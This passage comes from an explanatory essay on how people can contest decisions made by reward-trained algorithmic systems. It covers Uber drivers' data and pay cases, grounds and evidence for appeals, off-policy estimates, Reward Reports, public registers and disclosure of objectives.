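The foundation commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate the effect of dynamic pay. It used records of actual trips that the foundation had obtained through access requests. Its preliminary results are as follows:

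| | Netherlands | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers who lost income | 48% | 66.7% |
| Average loss among those drivers | €7,508 a year | £5,337 a year |
| Fall in their hourly pay, after inflation | €7.15 | £3.44 |

The averages leave out the drivers who did not lose, a slight majority in the Netherlands. If those drivers neither gained nor lost, the average loss across all the Dutch drivers would be 0.48 × €7,508, or about €3,600. If some of them gained, it would be smaller. Multiplying €7,508 by the total number of Dutch drivers would therefore greatly overstate the total loss.

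Drivers who ask for their data may also be more dissatisfied than other drivers, so losses may be more common in these records than among drivers overall. And pay can fall for other reasons, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. The court will have to decide what these drivers would have earned if Uber had kept the old rates.

The campaign also cites a University of Oxford study which, according to 24 Chasa, found that 82 per cent of Uber's UK drivers earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pay. This agrees with Oxera that most UK drivers lost, although the two percentages differ noticeably. The 82 per cent figure counts a driver who lost ten pence an hour the same as one who lost £5, so it doesn't show how much drivers lost. It also compares earnings before and after the change, which by itself can't show that dynamic pay caused the fall.

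Uber's spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company "categorically" rejected the allegations, though he had not yet seen the claim. He said most of the fare still goes to drivers and Uber's share has remained stable. The campaign says Uber sometimes takes more than half of a fare. Both statements could be true, because Uber's average share can stay the same while its share of individual fares varies widely.

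These losses are consistent with Uber's report that its learned values raised earnings by 0.52 per cent. Uber's experiment compared matching with and without those values, whereas Oxera looked at the change in how Uber sets pay. A driver could gain €3 a week from better matches but lose €140 from lower pay.

### What the drivers have obtained

Drivers have benefited most from getting their data. The foundation's estimates depend on trip records from access requests. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting them, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The format of the data also matters, because a driver with 5,000 trips can work out her hourly pay from a spreadsheet in minutes but would first have to copy the figures out of a PDF. In April 2023, the court held that a PDF is not machine-readable and gave Uber a month to provide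 the data in a format that is.

Drivers have had less success in getting explanations. The court of appeal ruled that Uber has to provide them, but of the three drivers who went back to court in October 2023, only one had received an explanation that the judge accepted.

The court awarded the €584,000 to two people. If the €825 million fine survives the appeal, it will go to the Dutch state, not to the drivers whose accounts Uber blocked. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them. In the claim over pay, a litigation funder covers the costs and may take up to 25 per cent of each driver's compensation if Uber doesn't pay the funder's fee. A driver who won £5,337 could then lose up to £1,334.

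A court has also ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This was a default judgment, made without hearing a defence from Uber, so it is weak evidence of what drivers can expect when the company contests a case.

The clearest change was to deactivation. The European Data Protection Board states that Uber has stopped the violations, which protects all drivers, including those who never complained. Drivers have not won a comparable change to how Uber matches them with trips. They have a right to learn the main factors behind the matching, but Uber still decides what counts as a reward and how much a driver's future prospects affect the trip she is offered today.

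## On what grounds can a reward-driven decision be contested?

Uber drivers had the most success contesting decisions when they could name a specific fault, such as an account blocked without a proper human check. It is harder to say what is wrong when the system gives a trip to another driver because that choice has a higher expected reward. To contest such a decision, a person needs both a procedure and a ground, meaning a claim that would make the decision wrong if true.

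Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, based on due process, the principle that people deserve a fair procedure before an authority takes something from them. They sort systems for contesting decisions along two axes. One runs from precise rules to open standards, and the other from systems that emphasise procedure to systems that also establish substantive rights, which concern the outcome itself. This gives four types, illustrated here with the imaginary tax office:

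| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | The office must answer an objection within 30 days | It must also withdraw the warrant if the debtor has paid |
| Open standard | The office must give debtors a fair chance to object | It must also avoid disproportionate hardship |

The right-hand column matters a lot when a system maximises a reward. If the debtor has only a procedure for objecting, an officer may check whether the warrant had the highest action value, find that it did, and reject her objection within the 30 days.

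In 2019, the Australian government consulted the public on eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published responses that discussed this idea. Some respondents saw contestability as a right in itself, and others as a means to fairness or accountability. Most imagined using the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal complaint followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Many wanted broader grounds than the government had proposed, including the training data, the decision rules and the effects on whole groups. However, most responses came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people affected by these decisions want.

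### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues give formal definitions for decisions that depend on an unobserved yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether she would repay a loan. They call this fact y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The normatively correct decision about person i is

d*(i) = y(i)

"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own principle of lending to people who will repay. The lender can't observe y in advance, so it has to rely on a probability. If p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x would repay, and τ (tau) is the lender's threshold, the epistemically correct decision is

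d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The lender's actual decision, d̂(x̃), uses its estimate of that probability and the features in its file, x̃, either of which may be wrong. A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*(i), and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and an applicant's file wrongly includes a default by another woman with the same name. The model gives the applicant 0.70, so the lender refuses her. Her true features would justify 0.82, so the refusal is epistemically contestable. If she would have repaid, it is normatively contestable too. If she would have lost her job and defaulted, the lender made the normatively correct decision by luck.

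The tax office has no such fact to predict, but one can adapt the epistemic definition by treating the correct action as the one with the highest true action value in the debtor's true state. The office actually chooses the action with the highest estimated value in her recorded state. Suppose the file lacks her May payment, so the office values the warrant at 1,070 and the letter at 390. If recording the payment would lower the warrant's value to 350 and leave the letter's at 390, she should have got a letter by the office's own standard.

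This adaptation takes the reward as given, so a debtor who thinks the office should care about hardship has no claim under it. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to an operator's own norms. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation, where an operator committed to its principles should give way if someone shows it has broken them. This approach makes sense for a borrower who would repay, because the lender wants to lend to her. It works less well for the debtor, who may lose her wages even if the office makes no mistake.

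### How far does an explanation get her?

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that several common types of explanation, even when combined with sound intuitions, can show only that a model makes an error somewhere near a person's case. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but its decision about this applicant may still be right.

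Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic because they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. They think an applicant can demand a review if changing only his race would have got him an interview, even if a smaller change to some other feature would also have worked.

But a person may need other evidence to contest a decision, even with the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his condition lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second claim. An applicant without such reports could do much less with the same counterfactual.

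A counterfactual is an inefficient way to find a plain error in the data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records wrongly show that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it included her debt-to-income ratio. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

### Six grounds for a challenge

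A debtor could contest a reward-trained system's decision on at least six grounds, each of which needs different evidence.

| Ground | Her complaint | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact in the state | "You credited my May payment to someone else" | The state on that day and her receipt |
| An omitted circumstance | "I lost my job last week" | Proof, and a reason why it matters |
| A forbidden action | "You seized my wages without a valid warrant" | The rules in force and the state |
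| A random exploratory choice | "You were testing warrants on me" | The recorded probability of each action |
| An unjustified reward weight | "You ignore the harm a levy does" | The reward, and what other weights would have led to |
| Unequal treatment of a group | "People from my district get more warrants" | Decisions about many people, or reruns on altered files |

A forbidden action is the simplest ground to prove, because a reviewer needs only the rule and the file. For a wrong fact, the office also has to correct the entry and rerun the policy, because some errors don't change the result.

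An omitted circumstance is harder to raise because the policy may have no way to take it into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if it would change the correct decision. They prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it takes extra evidence into account. Real operators rarely have a model that can do so, so the affected person has to explain why the evidence matters. The debtor who lost her job can use the office's own arithmetic to do this. If a levy would now collect nothing, a warrant followed by a levy loses 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280, while a letter loses at most its cost of 10.

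A decision made at random can be contested even if the system worked as designed. Suppose the office usually takes the best action, but 10 per cent of the time it picks a letter or a warrant at random, with equal probability. A debtor for whom the letter is best then has a 5 per cent chance of getting a warrant. If she gets one and the office reruns the policy, the rerun will probably produce a letter. If the office says it was trying to learn something, it should be able to show who approved the experiment and why a warrant was reasonable to try on her.

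Freiesleben and colleagues also propose evidence that doesn't identify any particular fault. Developers can often train several equally good models from the same data, differing only in choices such as the random starting point. Suppose the tax office trains ten such policies, and seven would issue the warrant while three would send a letter. At least three must be wrong, whichever action is correct, so a policy picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues think this kind of evidence can justify a reversal. A reversal seems too strong here, since most of the policies favour the warrant, but the disagreement is a good reason for an officer to look at the case. Even if all ten agreed, they could share an error from the records they learned from.

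### What one person's file can't prove

The debtor's file contains facts about her and the action the office took, but not the reward. A single decision reveals very little about the reward. In the version of the tax office with a hardship penalty, she gets a warrant whenever the penalty is below about 755. Her warrant therefore shows only that the penalty is below that figure, and it could be zero.

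An outsider could narrow down the size of the penalty by looking at other debtors' files. Suppose the office values a warrant against another debtor at 570 before any penalty, and a letter to him at 390. He would get a letter if the penalty were above (570 − 390) / 0.9 = 200, so if he got a warrant, the penalty is below 200. But the outsider would need the office's estimates for both debtors, and knowing the penalty wouldn't show whether it is justified.

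Showing unequal treatment also requires other people's files. If 30 per cent of debtors in one district get warrants and 20 per cent in another, a warrant against one woman is consistent with either rate. Even 100 files from each district would be weak evidence, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. With 1,000 files from each, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a gap. The auditor would still have to check whether the debtors differed in some relevant way, such as how much they owed.

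A debtor doesn't need to compare rates if she can have the policy rerun on her file with only her district changed. Huang and Grote point out that this supports a different claim. A system can treat one person worse because of her group without treating the whole group worse, and it can harm a group without harming every member. The number of reruns also grows quickly, because characteristics may have to be changed together. A woman who isn't white might have got an interview if she had been a white man, although changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With five yes-or-no characteristics that should not count, there are 31 combinations to test.

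*EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a US age discrimination case that settled for $365,000 in 2023, shows the value of comparing many people's results. According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), comparing results across applicants allowed the government agency that brought the case to show that the company's hiring algorithm systematically filtered out those over 55. The account doesn't suggest that the algorithm was reward-trained, but the same comparison would work on a learned policy.

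### What the operator has to record

Australian administrative law lets some people affected by a government decision request a statement of reasons. It should set out the findings on important facts, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe. They ask what such a statement would look like for an algorithm. For a reward-trained system, a reviewer would need something like the following record, which the operator should make at the moment of the decision:

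| What to record | Entry for the debtor |
|---|---|
| The state, with the source and date of each entry | Two letters unanswered; no payment in May, according to the payments database |
| The policy version | The version trained on 1 June |
| The available actions | Letter or warrant; the rules forbade a levy |
| The probability of each action | Letter 0.2, warrant 0.8 |
| The action taken, and any change by staff | Warrant, with no change |
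| The result, once known | Amount collected after costs |

The first two entries let a reviewer correct a fact and rerun the right policy. The list of available actions shows whether the office broke a rule and whether staff limits had removed a gentler option that day. The probabilities are the easiest to forget, because the office doesn't need them once it has acted. Without them, nobody can later tell a debtor how likely her treatment was, and an auditor loses the best way to compare the policy with an alternative.

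This record contains the first parts of a statement of reasons but not the reasons themselves. To give the reasons, the office would have to add the action values and an account of the reward.

### Estimating what another policy would have done

New York's developers weighted past results to estimate how their new policy would have performed. An auditor can use the same method to test a gentler policy without trying it on anyone:

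V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ] · rᵢ

Here V̂ is the estimated average result of the alternative policy, π, over n recorded decisions. For each decision i, sᵢ is the state, aᵢ is the action the office took and rᵢ is the result. The office's policy is μ (mu), so μ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the office recorded for that action. The fraction, called an importance weight, makes a result count for more if the alternative policy would have chosen that action more often than the office did.

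Suppose an auditor has records of ten similar debtors. The office gave each of them an 80 per cent chance of a warrant, and she wants to test a policy that would give each a 20 per cent chance.

| Action | Debtors | Office's probability | Alternative's probability | Weight | Average collected | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Letter | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 450 | 3,600 |

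The weighted total is 4,600, or 460 per debtor. The office collected 490 per debtor, so the gentler policy would have brought in about 30 less per debtor.

The auditor can also compare policies on an outcome other than the office's reward, such as rent arrears. Suppose two of the eight debtors who got warrants fell behind on their rent, and neither of those who got letters did. Then 20 per cent of these debtors fell into arrears under the office's policy, while the estimate for the gentler policy is 2 × 0.25 / 10, or 5 per cent. On these figures, the office would give up 200 for each debtor the gentler policy kept out of arrears. A debtor who thinks the reward is too harsh can then contest that specific trade-off.

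Ten cases are far too few in practice, because most of the estimate comes from the two letters. If one of them had collected nothing, the estimate would have fallen from 460 to 280. Long sequences make this worse, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. A debtor whose treatment had a weight of 4 at each of five steps would count 1,024 times.

The method also fails completely if the office never took the action in question. An operator that sometimes tries other actions therefore leaves better evidence for its critics than one that always takes the action it rates highest, although some people get worse decisions as a result.

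Recorded probabilities remove one weakness of New York's estimate, whose developers had to work out afterwards how likely officers had been to take each action. The problem returns if staff override the policy for reasons they don't write down. The result is also only an average, so it can't show that this debtor would have paid in response to a letter. That makes it much better support for a complaint about the policy than for an appeal against her warrant.

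### Getting hold of the evidence

These records help the debtor only if the office discloses them. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Of the 120 that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without any succeeded in one of 11.

Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of this difference, and the choice of cases supports this. The search of regulators' actions included settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, outcomes that the study also counts as successes. The study also recorded partial access when claimants could make specific, testable claims about a system, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such claims. One researcher did all the coding. The figures therefore don't show that someone who now lacks evidence would win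 nine times out of ten if she had it.

Evidence isn't always enough either. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access but lost because Section 230, a US law, protected the companies from liability. A lack of evidence can itself be a ground for contesting a decision. Lyons and colleagues describe how twelve Houston teachers challenged a statistical system, not known to be reward-trained, that their school district had used to evaluate teachers and end some of their contracts. The company behind it kept its method secret, and the teachers successfully argued that this had denied them due process because they couldn't meaningfully challenge the results.

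Stewart proposes a right to test a system with changed inputs before going to court. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, and Huang and Grote would allow people a limited number of queries of their own choosing. Such access makes it harder for an operator to select only the counterfactuals that suit it. The limit is necessary because outsiders could use unlimited queries to reconstruct the model or infer private information, but a person might waste her limited queries on the wrong questions. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the system and can help her choose.

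When someone asks what a reward-trained system would have done in a different state, the answer should come from the policy version that made the decision. It should also give the probability of each action, since a different action on a second run might be due to chance. These questions change only the state, so the answers can't show what would have happened with a different reward.

### Contestation as a structured argument

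Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose turning an appeal into a formal dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the operator. The institution decides in advance which kinds of argument are allowed, such as factual errors, broken norms, comparisons with similar people, or values such as fairness. Each argument has a premise and a conclusion, and falls into one of three types:

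- A supposition states a conclusion without support, such as "you should get a warrant". It is the weakest type.
- An association links a conclusion to other claims, such as "you should get a warrant because you missed a payment".
- A perception rests on the data that the system used, such as "our database shows no payment in May". It is generally the strongest type.

The representative starts by stating the decision as a supposition. The debtor can deny it without giving a reason, which has the same effect as asking why. When the office replies that she missed a payment, she can dispute that premise or present a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion, such as a rule against warrants for people on a payment plan. The two sides take turns until one has no argument strong enough to continue, and that side loses the appeal.

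This procedure would handle the May payment well. The office would have to rely on its database, she would produce her receipt, and they would dispute which is the better evidence. Dignum and colleagues allow people to dispute even perceptions if the data contain errors. The procedure also prevents the office from ending the discussion just by stating that the warrant had the highest value, because she can ask what that value depends on.

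It is much less clear how the dialogue would handle the reward. If the office says that it issued the warrant to maximise revenue, and she replies that this is unfair, somebody has to decide which argument is stronger. Dignum and colleagues leave most such questions to the context, including the institution's own policies. An office that ranked revenue above fairness in advance would win every time. Dignum and colleagues accept that people may also contest the list of allowed arguments, but that would be a different dispute from the one about her warrant.

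An automated arbitrator for such dialogues exists as a prototype, but Dignum and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in practice. A debtor would also need help putting her case in a formal language.

### Who has to do the work?

Being able to contest a decision protects only the people who do so. For four years, an Australian government system later nicknamed Robodebt matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically demanded money from people. It is not known to have been reward-trained. In its letters, the government pressed people to prove that they did not owe the money, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Lyons and colleagues (2021) recount that some people won at a tribunal, but the system kept running. The government conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action, and by then many vulnerable people had received demands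 and never challenged them.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save a government money. Robodebt suggests that this happens only if someone has the duty and the power to act on successful appeals. Acting on these appeals would be fairly cheap with good records. After finding the debtor's missing payment, the tax office could look for other payments credited to the wrong account. It could then correct those files and rerun the same policy version on them, so that her appeal also helps people who never complained.

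Appeals also favour people with time, money and confidence. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how or expected no reply. Several respondents to the Australian consultation wanted to allow class actions, or to let organisations contest decisions on people's behalf. These changes would help most with challenges to reward weights and group treatment, for which an individual rarely has enough evidence.

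Even a free and simple appeal is of little use if the reviewer always upholds the machine's decision. Respondents to the consultation warned of complacency and fatigue among human reviewers, and Lyons and colleagues add that people often see technology as more objective than humans. An office could test for this by slipping 50 plainly wrong warrants into a reviewer's ordinary work. If she reversed only 15, debtors would have good reason to doubt her approvals.

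Hiding the system's choice until the reviewer has made her own would reduce deference, but it creates a problem specific to systems that plan ahead. A reviewer who doesn't know about the expected levy may judge the warrant by its immediate result, a loss of 100, and overturn it for the wrong reason. The office could ask her to write down her own choice and reasons first, then show her the forecast and require her to explain any change of mind. She would also need the debtor's evidence from the start, because if she sees only the file, she will make the same mistake about the May payment as the system.

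## Can the reward itself be disclosed and challenged?

If the debtor wins her appeal, the tax office withdraws the warrant against her. The reward that led to it stays in place, so the system may issue the same kind of warrant against someone else. Debtors could win hundreds of appeals without anyone deciding whether the office should take hardship into account. To settle that, people outside the office need to know what reward it chose and have some way to change it, preferably before the system has acted against thousands of debtors.

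### What a Reward Report contains

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, make the most direct proposal. Most of them also wrote the white paper that sorted the risks of reward training into four design choices. A Reward Report is a document in which an operator or designer sets out what a system optimises and why, then records every later change. It has six parts:

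| Part | What it records | What the tax office might write |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward applies, whom to contact | The collections division, from 1 June |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, what the reward includes, what staff monitor outside it, known failures | Money minus costs; staff monitor rent arrears |
| Institutional interface | Whose job the system takes over, who has a stake, how people get explanations and contest decisions | It replaces officers' choice of action; debtors can appeal |
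| Implementation | The exact reward and its scaling, the state, the actions, the data, the retraining | Discount factor 0.9; retrained monthly |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after deployment, and how far to trust them | Estimates from past cases, with few warrants against shopkeepers |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an early review, a changelog | Every six months, or if levies rise by 10 per cent |

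The second part would help the debtor most. It separates performance metrics, which the reward includes, from oversight metrics, which staff only monitor, and the designer has to say why the oversight metrics are not in the reward. If the office filled in a Reward Report honestly, she could learn from it whether the office had left out hardship on purpose, which she couldn't learn from a table of reward components.

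In the fifth part, designers can also compare how the system behaves under different specifications. The tax office could report how many warrants it would issue with a hardship penalty of zero, 500 and 800, which would give critics specific alternatives to argue for.

### How it differs from documentation for fixed models

Developers already publish model cards, which describe how well a trained model performs and for whom, and datasheets, which describe the data. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards would not be enough for a system that keeps changing. The cards don't record why the designers chose a learning system, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. If the tax office wrote one card in March and another in September, a reader could see that the number of warrants had fallen but couldn't see that someone had added a hardship penalty,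 or why.

They call the changelog the key difference. Each entry records what changed and what prompted the change, and refers back to earlier versions. In *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a Hugging Face course unit by the paper's co-author Nathan Lambert, the changelog also covers problems that users notice, such as harmful behaviour. Besides a regular schedule, the operator names events that require an update, such as a metric passing a safety threshold or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to make one.

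### A worked example at a motorway exit

The fullest example concerns Project Flow, a real research tool for controlling traffic. The deployment in the example is hypothetical. California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a reward-trained system to prevent stop-and-go traffic near a freeway exit by recommending speeds and lanes to connected self-driving cars. The reward at time t is

r(t) = v_des − |v_des − v(t)| − α Σ max[ h_max − hᵢ(t), 0 ]

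Here v_des is the desired traffic speed, 25 metres a second, and v(t) is the actual speed. For each connected car i, hᵢ(t) is the gap in seconds to the vehicle in front, and a penalty starts when that gap falls below h_max, which is one second. The weight α is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres a second and one car follows at 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 19.96.

An outsider can work out from this that ten cars with no gap at all would reduce the reward only as much as a slowdown of one metre a second, although a crash would end the simulation and forfeit all later rewards. The report also gives the discount factor, 0.999 for each step of a fifth of a second, so a reward loses half its value in a little over two minutes. Outside readers can also catch mistakes, such as the report's figure of 1,800 steps for an hour-long simulation, which would have 18,000 at this step length.

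The invented changelog covers eight months:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.1, October 2020 | The designers draft the report after simulations |
| 0.2, January 2021 | Caltrans starts a trial and agrees to meet two cities' officials about every six weeks |
| 0.3, February 2021 | The system does worse than predicted, so the designers extend the stretch of road it plans over from 500 to 800 metres |
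| 0.4, April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the system holds back diesel vehicles; officials start to monitor this but leave the reward alone |
| 0.5, May 2021 | Officials note far fewer diesel vehicles at the exit and change nothing |
| 0.6, June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets; officials trace the cause and set up a taskforce |

Nobody could have predicted the trouble from the formula, which doesn't include diesel vehicles or the streets beyond the exit. The changelog helped officials find the cause quickly once residents complained. But officials had a metric showing the problem in May and did nothing, apparently because nobody had decided in advance how large a drop would require action. The reward was the same in the last changelog entry as in the first.

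The city departments have the formal right to contest the system, and Caltrans decides whether to include the public's comments in later reports. There is a taskforce for drivers of diesel lorries, but an individual driver has no procedure for contesting the system herself. Because the deployment is fictional, the example shows how Gilbert and colleagues expect the document to work, but not whether real officials would keep it up to date.

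### Has anyone adopted Reward Reports?

No agency or company is known to have adopted reward reports. The project's website, Reward Reports, lists none, and a few searches of the web and of research papers found none. This evidence is limited because a company could keep its reports private.

The closest thing to a company's report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Gilbert and colleagues wrote it with help from Meta's team, and found that some measures of success remained undefined, that Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model, and that users had no direct recourse beyond voting against a message. Hugging Face notes that companies with influential systems face little regulation, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public". But the report's sections on how Meta measured the reward and on engineering tricks are blank, which suggests that the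 public can do little when a company doesn't supply the facts.

### Public registers

Governments have gone further with registers, which list the automated systems that public bodies use. The US federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive (2026). Reinforcement learning falls within its scope, since the CIO Council's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) includes it in the definition of AI.

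But the inventory has no field for the reward. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, agencies describe the problem a system should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, its data and the demographic variables it uses. For deployed high-impact systems, they also report whether people can appeal and how the agency consulted the public. A federal agency with a system like New York's could truthfully write "collect overdue taxes" without mentioning that the system gives no weight to hardship.

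Registers can still reveal that a system exists. FedScoop reports that the 2023 inventory disclosed the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis program not known to be reward-trained. The entry was missing from the Justice Department's inventory a year later, so someone who wanted to challenge the program could no longer use the inventory to track it.

In the UK, central government bodies must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) includes tools that only score or sort cases, so the duty applies even when an official makes the final decision. Open Government Partnership describes two tiers of information, a short summary of what the tool does and why, and a longer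 account of its technical details, data, risks and procurement. A public body could state the reward in the second tier. Adding a question to the UK form about what the system maximises and what it leaves out would take little work and give affected people more information than a general description of benefits.

### Impact assessments before deployment

An impact assessment makes an agency consider possible harm before it starts using a system. Canada requires one for automated government decisions. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score determines the safeguards, such as outside review or a human decision-maker. Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a program that sorts visitor visa applications, though the program is not known to be reward-trained. According to the assessment, the program could approve part of a routine application automatically but could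 not refuse anyone.

For the tax office, this would be the best time to argue about the reward, because the designer can still change it without reversing anybody's warrant. The assessors could ask why the reward has no term for hardship and refuse to approve the system until it has one. But they would have to rely on predictions. The problem with diesel vehicles in the motorway example appeared only after deployment, so an assessment that the agency never reopened would have missed it. Gilbert and colleagues offer Reward Reports as a way to connect the reviews before and after deployment. An agency could use the assessment as the first version of the report and add to it from then on.

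### Bargaining over the objective

Workers can sometimes negotiate a system's objective. Since 2021, Spanish law has entitled workers' representatives to learn the parameters, rules and instructions of algorithms that affect working conditions. Later that year, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT that included information about its algorithms and a joint committee to discuss them. The company's system is not known to be reward-trained. The unions mainly gained a right to be informed, which is weaker than a right to set the objective, but a union that knows the objective can raise it at the next pay talks.

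A union of ride-hailing drivers could ask for a specific change, such as an extra 1.5 points for each minute a driver has waited. In the earlier example based on Lyft's method, the driver at the station was 60 points behind the driver in the suburb, however long she had waited. With the extra points, she would draw level with a newly arrived suburban driver after 40 minutes. The suburban driver would then wait longer, so the union would have to decide which of its members should gain.

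Bargaining works because workers can withhold their labour. Debtors have no such leverage over a tax office, nor do patients over a hospital or rejected applicants over an employer.

### Letting affected people set the weights

Another approach is to ask people what they would choose and build their answers into the system. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 study that Gilbert and colleagues list among proposals for governing AI, did this with a charity that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would choose a recipient, partly by comparing pairs of options. For each donation, the algorithm ranked recipients by the models' votes. The researchers reported that this improved the distribution of food and people's sense that the procedure was fair. The algorithm did not learn from rewards, but answers to the same questions could be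 used to set a reward weight.

Suppose the tax office asks a panel of officials and debtors how much extra money would justify seizing somebody's wages. The officials say 400 on average and the debtors say 900. If each group has ten seats and the office uses the panel's average, the hardship penalty is 650, which is below the earlier threshold of about 755, so the imaginary debtor still gets a warrant. With 15 debtors and five officials, the average is 775 and she gets a letter instead, so whoever allocates the seats determines the outcome.

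Panels also need to see the effects of their choices. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reward design as slow, expensive trial and error, because each attempt requires fully training a system. A panel that meets for one afternoon may have to choose a number without seeing its effect. The office could train several versions beforehand, as long as it let the panel ask for others.

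### Why the weights don't reveal the policy

Suppose three tax offices train their systems on different records but publish the same reward: money collected, minus costs, minus 500 for the hardship of each levy, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| What the office's records show | Value of a warrant | Value of a letter | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levies collect 1,500 on average | −100 + 0.9 × (1,500 − 200 − 500) = 620 | 390 | Warrant |
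| Levies collect 1,000 on average | −100 + 0.9 × (1,000 − 200 − 500) = 170 | 390 | Letter |
| Nobody has tried a levy, so the system values it at zero | −100 | 390 | Letter |

A debtor who read only the reward could not tell which office would send her a warrant. She might also mistake the weight of 500 for a serious commitment to avoiding hardship, when the first office would send her a warrant with or without it.

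Training can widen the gap between the formula and the behaviour. *Eureka* (2023) uses a language model to write and revise rewards, and instructs it that if a component's value hardly changes during training, the system has failed to optimise that component as written. A hardship penalty could fail in this way if the office records hardship only when a debtor complains and few do. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for programming systems, advises developers to check that a proxy tracks real success before relying on it, and the same check makes sense for a published reward.

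This is a good reason to publish more than the reward. If the first office also published how often it issues warrants to different groups and how many levies it carries out, readers could see that its penalty had little effect. They would still need the reward to know whether the office had intended the harm it found, accepted it or overlooked it.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The UK government accepts that publishing details may help people game a tool. In such cases, it usually tells public bodies to give a broader description, such as the type of data, and to withhold a whole entry only when necessary. One of its model entries withholds the datasets behind a defence tool because attackers might learn how to evade it. The policy includes no figures on how often disclosure has led to gaming.

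The danger depends on what the operator discloses. A debtor who learns that having a bank account the office knows about makes a warrant more likely can move her money. Learning that the office maximises revenue after costs would help her very little. An office can therefore disclose its objective without revealing how it finds assets. Some responses to disclosure are welcome, such as paying off a third of the debt to avoid a warrant.

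But revealing an objective can sometimes do harm. If the IRS had announced that it was looking for overclaimed credits, business owners who hid income would have known they were relatively safe from audits. A published hardship penalty gives debtors a reason to invent hardship. The IRS could respond with more random audits, and the tax office could ask for proof, such as a letter of dismissal, but both cost money and burden honest people. An operator that refuses to publish its reward should have to explain how people could misuse the information, and should still have to show the reward to an independent auditor.

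### Is the reward a trade secret?

A company may have spent years finding a reward that works, and a competitor could copy it quickly if it were disclosed, so the company may claim it as a trade secret. In the EU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* established that a court or authority can weigh such a claim before deciding what to reveal. The UK government warns public bodies against using commercial exemptions too broadly. It says that suppliers of tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with the transparency expected of the public sector, and that public bodies should say so when they invite bids.

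This answer is convincing for a tax office, which has no competitors and ought to know what its system is for. The office could require disclosure in the contract and buy from another supplier if the first refused. The answer is less convincing for Uber or Lyft, because disclosing the reward would reveal their business strategy. They could still disclose the components of the reward without the weights, so that drivers would know whether the system maximises their earnings or the passenger's fare.

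Publishing exact weights is at least possible in practice. *MovieLens*, a film recommendation service run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, ranks films by

0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

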